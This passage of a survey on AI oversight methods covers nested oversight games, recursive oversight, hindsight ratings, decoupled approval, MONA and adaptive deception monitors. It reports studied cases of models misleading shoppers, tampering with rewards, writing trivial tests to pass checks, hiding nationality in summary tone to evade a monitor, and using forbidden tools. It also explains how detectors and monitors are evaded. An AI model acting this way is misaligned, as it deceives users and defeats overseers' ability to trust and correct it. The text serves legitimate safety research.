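Two sides with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then plotted these scores against general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. They expected each curve to be flat while a model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line, and flatten again once the model plays as well as possible.

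In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, it helped Houdinis more, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones.

The fitted lines can also predict how often oversight succeeds when trusted models oversee slightly stronger ones, which then become the next overseers. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, and both improve at the same rate. A single step to a Houdini that is 400 points more able then succeeds 50% of the time. If this is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall chance falls to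 52% because more steps can fail.

If Guards (overseers) and Houdinis (systems trying to evade them) are evenly matched when equally capable, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and only 6% with two. Adding steps therefore helps only when the overseer starts with an advantage, such as better information or an easier task.

| Game | Predicted success with a 400-point gap in general ability |
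|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures are already for the best number of steps, and they fall further as the gap grows. Debate looks much safer than the other games largely because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

However, Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest by assuming that each step's outcome is independent of the others, which is false if there is a shared blind spot. They also prompted the Houdinis to deceive instead of training them to, and Chatbot Arena measures which answers users prefer, so a model may gain points there by pleasing people. The exact percentages are therefore not forecasts for real oversight. Developers could still measure whether extra ability helps the overseer or the model being overseen more before they rely on many levels of oversight.

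### Recursion in newer AI agents

Recent work on models that call copies of themselves mostly aims to solve harder tasks, but it also gives some evidence about how errors spread. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model splits a long task and passes the parts to further calls. Qwen3-Coder did worse on average with deeper recursion because it often made syntax errors, and its sub-calls made them too. How a model first split the task also mattered a great deal, although models often recovered from a bad split.

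*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. When a sub-task ends, the system keeps only the answer and discards the reasoning, so mistakes in that reasoning cannot mislead other parts of the work. But this also makes oversight harder, because if the answer is misleading, the reasoning that might have exposed it is gone unless developers store it elsewhere for inspection.

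*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a model that splits tasks, solves the parts, and writes the criteria for judging them. If the reward for writing criteria depended on task success, the solver and the evaluator could adapt to each other, raising scores without improving the work. The method therefore trains the model to write criteria using a separate signal. Using the resulting evaluations to choose between attempts improved results further without more training.

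### Work that does not divide cleanly

Some qualities of a work are not visible in any single part. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which resentment builds through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Shi and colleagues point out that sub-tasks can also fail because of vague instructions or lost context, and they consider it an open question which tasks can be usefully divided.

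Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei reply that the division of a task does not have to be efficient or complete. To compare two designs for a transit system, a person could ask about costs, risks and the needs of different passengers, and still make the overall judgment. Human organisations outperform individuals in many fields despite the difficulty of dividing work. The trained model can also learn to consider a problem as a whole, even if the team that produced its training data did not.

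This answer is good when the sub-questions omit something at random, but weaker when the worker benefits from the omission, because training then pushes the work towards whatever the sub-questions do not cover.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a harder case, in which AI agents research whether the next AI is safe. Someone has to judge how relevant each experiment is, and experts may disagree even after dividing the question into parts. Dividing it still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but it is unknown whether they do in this kind of research.

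### Manipulation that no single helper sees

A piece of work can be misleading even when each part looks harmless. In the bridge report, each of the 60 exclusions might have a plausible explanation, such as a loose cable or a low battery. If 60 helpers each checked one exclusion, they could all honestly approve the one they saw. Someone would have to consider all 60 together to see that the exclusions mostly removed high readings.

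*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the more general objection that a group of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned as a whole. If many people each carried out one small step of an advanced method for training neural networks, without understanding the method, they could all mean well and still not know whether the system they were running served a good or bad purpose.

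One reply is that developers would build up to such a system gradually, with each model only slightly more capable than the aligned team overseeing it. The team would then have a fair chance of understanding what each model does. But this approach requires a trustworthy first model, and training even a fairly weak one may require a learning process powerful enough to produce hidden goals.

Bowkis and colleagues show that combining the parts can go wrong even when every part is correct. Suppose ten research papers each give evidence that a new AI is safe, but all depend on the same doubtful assumption about how AI systems behave. Someone who treats them as ten independent findings will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of recursive oversight have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain judgments that may all be wrong for the same reason. They suggest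 having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check more thoroughly. Each set of studies would be scored by how well another agent can use it to predict the original conclusions.

### Helpers that cooperate against the overseer

The helpers may be copies of the model they judge and could learn to protect one another. If the bridge report's author and its reviewer both gain when the person approves, the reviewer has a reason to leave out the 60 readings.

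Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expect copies of a model to be easier to manage than human colleagues, because each copy is trained only to answer its own question, so there are no office politics or conflicting interests. Separate rewards help to keep it that way. Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary only for its own rating, so a low-level summary earned nothing extra when people liked the final one.

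Giving copies of a model separate rewards removes an incentive for them to cooperate, but they can still fail together because they share blind spots, as described earlier for AI assistants.

### Starting from a corrupted first level

The first helper in recursive reward modelling, A₁, learns from unaided human ratings, so it can learn to mislead people. If raters prefer short, reassuring lists of omissions, A₁ may learn to leave awkward omissions off its lists. People then use those lists to train A₂, and A₂'s mistakes become harder to notice because its reviews agree with the lists.

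The standard reply is to start with tasks that people can judge almost perfectly, such as comparing two short data files, where a program can count the missing rows. This works better for the bridge example than for advice on a personal conflict, where even the smallest sub-question may depend on how much a rater likes being agreed with. Developers can also keep checking a sample of low-level answers against the original evidence after higher levels have started to use them.

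Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could test such defences. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could test recursive oversight in a similar way by planting a misleading answer at the lowest level and recording how far up it travels. Repeating the test after training on the overseers' judgments would show whether the surviving errors are becoming harder to catch.

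## Changing what is rated, when, and by whom

Assistants, debates and recursive oversight are meant to improve the rater's judgment. Developers can also change the feedback by collecting ratings later, asking about a different action, interpreting the ratings differently, or getting them from something other than a person.

### Waiting for the outcome

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely claims that one model has it. A rating collected at the end of the conversation rewards the false claim, because the shopper is still pleased and will be disappointed only when the television arrives.

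Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two estimates of how much a person will benefit from acting on advice:

foresight value = average of U(s) over the person's beliefs about s

hindsight value = average of U(s) over a simulator's beliefs about s

Here s is the state of the world, including whether the television has 8K resolution, and U(s) is the benefit the person can expect in that state. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving the person false beliefs, but it cannot raise the hindsight value that way if the simulator never reads the conversation. Good advice still earns a higher rating because the conversation affects what the person chooses.

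Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice could harm them. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) instead uses a language model to simulate what the person does next and what happens as a result. The rater sees this simulated outcome before rating the advice.

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop, where the chatbot could see the features of three products but the shopper could not. The shopper's utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

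| When the rater gave the training ratings | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. By the end, satisfaction was almost perfect, yet at least 71% of shoppers had bought something that did not meet their requirement. This minimum follows from the utility score, in which only those purchases counted as negative. Training with DPO did somewhat less damage, with a utility of −0.51.

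A study with 200 people then compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
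| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differed between a chatbot that helped people and one that misled them. The training ratings came from a language model, but this result suggests that immediate ratings from people would have done little to correct the misleading chatbot.

The simulator can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. Utility stayed positive with the smaller simulator, which supports this argument. But a chatbot can exploit an error without causing it. If the simulator always assumes that cheap televisions last ten years, training will favour recommending them, however soon they break. The shop was also easy to simulate because success depended on a listed feature, and no such list exists for the results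 of advice about a marriage or an illness.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Suppose rewards vary by at most one point per step, and γ is the discount applied to each later step. Liang and colleagues proved that stopping after N steps then changes the difference in value between two policies by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. When later rewards matter almost as much as immediate ones, the simulation must run much longer.

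Rating in hindsight does not help when the outcome never reveals the harm. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have marked down a chatbot that talked them out of a suitable product. Williams and colleagues' booking model similarly learned to discourage people from travelling. Hindsight also cannot settle which wishes should count if the AI has changed what the person wants.

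### Rating an action the AI did not take

An AI's actions can affect how people rate everything it does. A personal assistant might learn to put its user in a generous mood, for example. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes separating the action that influences the rater from the action being rated. At each step, the AI draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the rater judges the other. Training then changes the probability of the judged action.

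Suppose an assistant can book a restaurant, which deserves 5 points, or compliment the user, which deserves 2. A compliment also adds 4 points to the user's next rating. Ordinary training gives the booking 5 points and the compliment 6, so it favours compliments. With decoupled approval, if the assistant takes each action half the time, the compliments raise the average rating of both actions by 2 points. The booking then averages 7 and the compliment 4, which preserves the true difference of 3 points.

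The general proof works the same way. The observed rating is the deserved approval of the judged action plus an error caused by the action carried out. Because the AI draws the two actions independently, the error raises all ratings equally on average and cancels out of the expected update.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which agents collected apples. The game stored feedback to the agents as the distance between two blocks that the agents could push. The results in the table come from policy-gradient training, except those in the first and last rows, which come from a related algorithm.

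| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, open to tampering | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards, protected from tampering | 6% | 14.8 |

With decoupled approval, agents' return was about 7% lower than with protected rewards. In a version based on Q-learning, it was 20% lower, and tampering fell only to 12%. Most of the reduction in tampering came from basing rewards on approval of single actions, which gave agents no reason to create later opportunities for tampering. Decoupling removed much of the rest.

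The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test whether people can give accurate approval. People may find it harder to judge an action that nobody carried out, because they have to imagine its consequences.

The proof also assumes that the AI's influence raises the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises ratings of that action in particular, as when an assistant persuades the user that compliments are especially valuable. Language models pose a more basic problem, because a rater has to read an answer to judge it, and an invented statistic can mislead the rater about that answer even if the model never sends the answer to a user. Decoupling protects against changes to a rater's mood or equipment, but not against deception in the answers being rated.

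### Rewarding one step at a time

Some manipulation pays off only after several steps. An adviser might build trust for nine turns and exploit it in the tenth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to remove the reward for such plans. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In simplified form, the two objectives are:

ordinary training: maximise the reward now + all expected later rewards

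MONA: maximise the reward now + an overseer's forecast of how useful this step will be

The AI can still learn to take steps that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help. Building trust in turn three gets no extra reward if it is useful only for a deception in turn ten. However, if the trust-building takes the form of flattery, a rater who enjoys being flattered may still reward it in turn three.

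In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task, then a program to pass them. An AI judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so a program could pass them without solving the task. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests did not affect how the model learned to write them. The model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests, even though nobody had identified the trick.

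In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan using only its summary. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances as a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA did not hide nationality in its summaries, and did about as well as possible without knowing it.

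MONA's main drawback is that an AI cannot learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. An overseer would have given it little approval, since top players first took it for a blunder and only later considered it brilliant. In a small grid world, agents with less accurate overseers had to plan further ahead to perform well, but planning too far ahead led them to block a camera and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, for which they think monitoring is usually enough.

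MONA also does not prevent misbehaviour that pays off in a single step. The programming model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The AI can also still benefit from sycophancy, or from misleading the overseer about how useful a step will be. Developers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

Farquhar and colleagues also disagree with RLHS about basing rewards on outcomes. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with the result a fixed copy of the model achieved using each summary. The model being trained soon learned again to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries because this improved the copy's decisions. They expect simulated outcomes to reward harmful plans that people do not understand, and prefer to use forecasts and address sycophancy in other ways.

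Which approach is safer probably depends on the task. Rating in hindsight is attractive for shopping advice, where the plan is simple and someone can check whether the television has 8K resolution. An agent that works for hundreds of steps may be able to fake the outcome, so judging each step in advance is more appealing there. Neither approach works well if people can't judge the steps or the result.

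### Correcting for what the rater believed

Developers can also leave the rating as it is and change how training interprets it. If raters approve of the hovering robot hand because they think it has grasped the object, a developer who knows this can credit the approval to grasping. The developer then rewards real grasps instead of hovering. Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works or contains a security flaw:

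rating = sum of (how strongly the rater believes each feature is present × its value)

true return = sum of (how strongly each feature is really present × its value)

Suppose a rater gives a working program 4 points and deducts 10 for a security flaw they notice. A flawed program then gets 4 points when the rater misses the flaw and −6 when they notice it. If they miss it 90% of the time, flawed programs average 3 points, and an ordinary reward model would deduct only 1 point for the flaw. A developer who knows when the rater noticed the flaw can recover the full 10-point deduction and give every flawed program −6.

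This method can work even when raters miss some flaws. Lang and Forré proved that ratings reveal the true return if adding and scaling the rater's beliefs can reproduce the features of every possible outcome. This condition requires raters to sometimes notice each kind of flaw that could occur. If they never notice security flaws, the ratings are consistent with any value for those flaws, even a positive one. The method could therefore correct for manipulation that raters usually miss, but not for a kind they always miss. It also assumes that the AI has not changed what the rater values.

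Nobody can list all of a rater's concepts and beliefs, so Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal activity as the features. One version of the model would represent what the rater believed, and another would represent what really happened. Developers would learn the value of each feature from the first version and apply those values to the second. To imitate the rater, they could use a less capable, earlier version of the model or prompt it to think like a typical evaluator. But a prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally.

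A simpler version is possible if raters lack only information. In Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, developers could train the reward model on the log the rater saw, then use it to score the full record of the agent's actions. This relies on the model having learned to reward successful installation and being able to detect a hidden failure when the full record shows one. Lang and Forré did not test any of these proposals experimentally.

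### Hoping the model learns what raters meant

In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers train a capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor and hope it learns what the supervisor intended without copying the supervisor's mistakes. This doesn't require an explicit model of the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré trace the approach to a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues and distinguish it from easy-to-hard generalisation, which uses only examples that people can judge reliably and relies on the model to apply what it learns to harder ones.

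The hope that a model will learn what raters meant, despite their mistakes, is most plausible when the mistakes are random. If raters label 5% of answers wrongly and in no pattern, a model that has learned what they meant and a model that has learned to predict their labels will both match about 95% of new labels. But if the mistakes all come from approving wrong answers supported by convincing invented statistics, the model that predicts labels can match every one, while the model that learned what raters meant still matches 95%, so training favours copying the mistakes.

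The approach therefore fails most easily on errors with a learnable pattern. Such errors can also teach an AI to simulate its evaluators instead of being honest. The model might still follow the intended rule if training stops before it learns the exceptions, and Harris and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that strong models correct some of a weaker model's errors.

### Replacing the human judge

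An automatic check, such as a program that runs tests, is unaffected by flattery or fatigue, and it removes the rater's beliefs from the reward for the qualities it measures. It doesn't help with qualities it doesn't measure, such as whether advice is fair, and an AI may learn to pass it without doing the work. Farquhar and colleagues' programming model exploited a weak check by writing its own easy tests. Tests that someone else writes and keeps hidden are harder to exploit.

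A learned detector can work perfectly at first and then fail when an agent is trained against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering with the blocks, and it caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. When they trained an agent with a penalty for detected tampering, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

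AI raters can judge work that has no automatic test. In Constitutional AI, a well-known version of RLAIF (training on AI feedback), the rater follows a written set of principles. AI raters are cheap enough to examine far more work than people could, and Liang and colleagues cite research in which RLAIF performed about as well as RLHF. But AI raters may still share people's blind spots, even if average performance is similar.

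The simulated shop suggests that AI raters can share human raters' blind spots. The chatbot learned to mislead Llama-3.1-70B, a rater with about ten times as many parameters. Like a human shopper, the rater could not see the product features when it gave an immediate rating. It did much better when it saw the outcome first, so changing the evidence mattered more than using an AI rater. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics judge could see the whole solution and was still fooled by text that impersonated a judge.

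### A monitor that adapts to the agent

Li and colleagues divide the judge's job between two models. A monitor reads the full record of an agent's work and looks for deception, and a verifier decides whether the monitor's report is correct. The agent and monitor keep learning, while the verifier stays fixed. The verifier is meant to give the monitor these scores:

| Monitor's report | Score, V |
|---|---|
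| Exposes real deception, with evidence | +c |
| Correctly finds no deception | 0 |
| Makes a false accusation, gives a flawed report or misses deception | −c |

The monitor receives V, and the agent receives its ordinary reward minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the experiments, negative scores did not affect the agent, so it gained nothing from a false accusation. If task rewards range from 0 to 1 and c is 1, setting λ above 1 makes the penalty for exposed deception larger than the maximum task reward.

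The verifier can make some mistakes. Let ε be the largest possible gap between its average score for a report and the correct score. When an agent is honest, a correct report should score 0 and a false accusation −c. In the worst case, the verifier scores them −ε and −c + ε. The correct report still scores higher if −ε is greater than −c + ε, so ε must be less than c/2. Li and colleagues proved that the agent is then honest and the monitor accurate in every equilibrium, provided that a truly optimal honest policy exists and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception.

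The tests of this method used agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a search task, the agents could use a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. In a role-playing task, a user questioned them about a hidden motive or a mistake they had made. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with training against the monitor.

| Agent | Forbidden tool use: ordinary | With monitor | Deceptive role-play: ordinary | With monitor |
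|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.7% | 0.0% | 93.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.9% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 7.2% |

Forbidden tool use also fell to almost zero in a shopping task, and the agents completed 67% to 86% of purchases without it. Deception in role-play was low but not close to zero. Those figures are less certain because another AI model classified the answers, and it disagreed with human annotators on 6.7% of a sample, which is about the same as the rate of deception that remained.

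Updating the monitor was important. When the agent, Qwen3-8B, trained against one type of fixed monitor, 80.1% of its role-play answers were deceptive, far more than with no monitor. Deception fell at first, then rose as the agent found wording that the monitor accepted. A monitor that kept learning could respond to these changes, even with 3 billion parameters to the agent's 8 billion. With that smaller monitor, 5.6% of the agent's role-play answers were deceptive.

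The results still depended on the fixed verifier, Qwen3-8B. The monitor had to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence against it, and software checked that both quotations appeared in the record. The verifier then reasoned in writing about whether the evidence supported the accusation. It accepted 51% of false reports when the quotation check was removed, and rejected 87% of valid reports when the written reasoning was removed. In both cases, forbidden tool use returned to almost 100%.

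Li and colleagues estimate ε/c as twice the larger of these two error rates, so the limit of one half corresponds to an error rate of 25%. The complete system's larger error rate was 9% with Qwen3-8B as the verifier and 24%, just within the limit, with Gemma-3-4B. These rates are averages, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case. A verifier that is wrong 9% of the time overall might always miss one kind of deception, which the agent could learn to use during training.

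The search task was also relatively easy for the verifier, because using a forbidden tool leaves a clear trace. But a warm description of the worse of two hotels breaks no explicit rule, so to call it manipulative, the verifier would have to judge whether the wording was unfair. Earlier experiments found both people and language models unreliable at recognising manipulation from text.

Using AI raters therefore replaces one manipulable judge with another. This can still be an improvement, because whether a quotation supports an accusation is a narrower question than whether an answer is good. People can also check a sample of the verifier's decisions against the full record. If they find a kind of case it misses, they can retrain it, but they need correct labels for those cases. When people miss the manipulation too, those labels would have to come from better evidence, such as a hidden test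 or an outcome that the AI could not influence.
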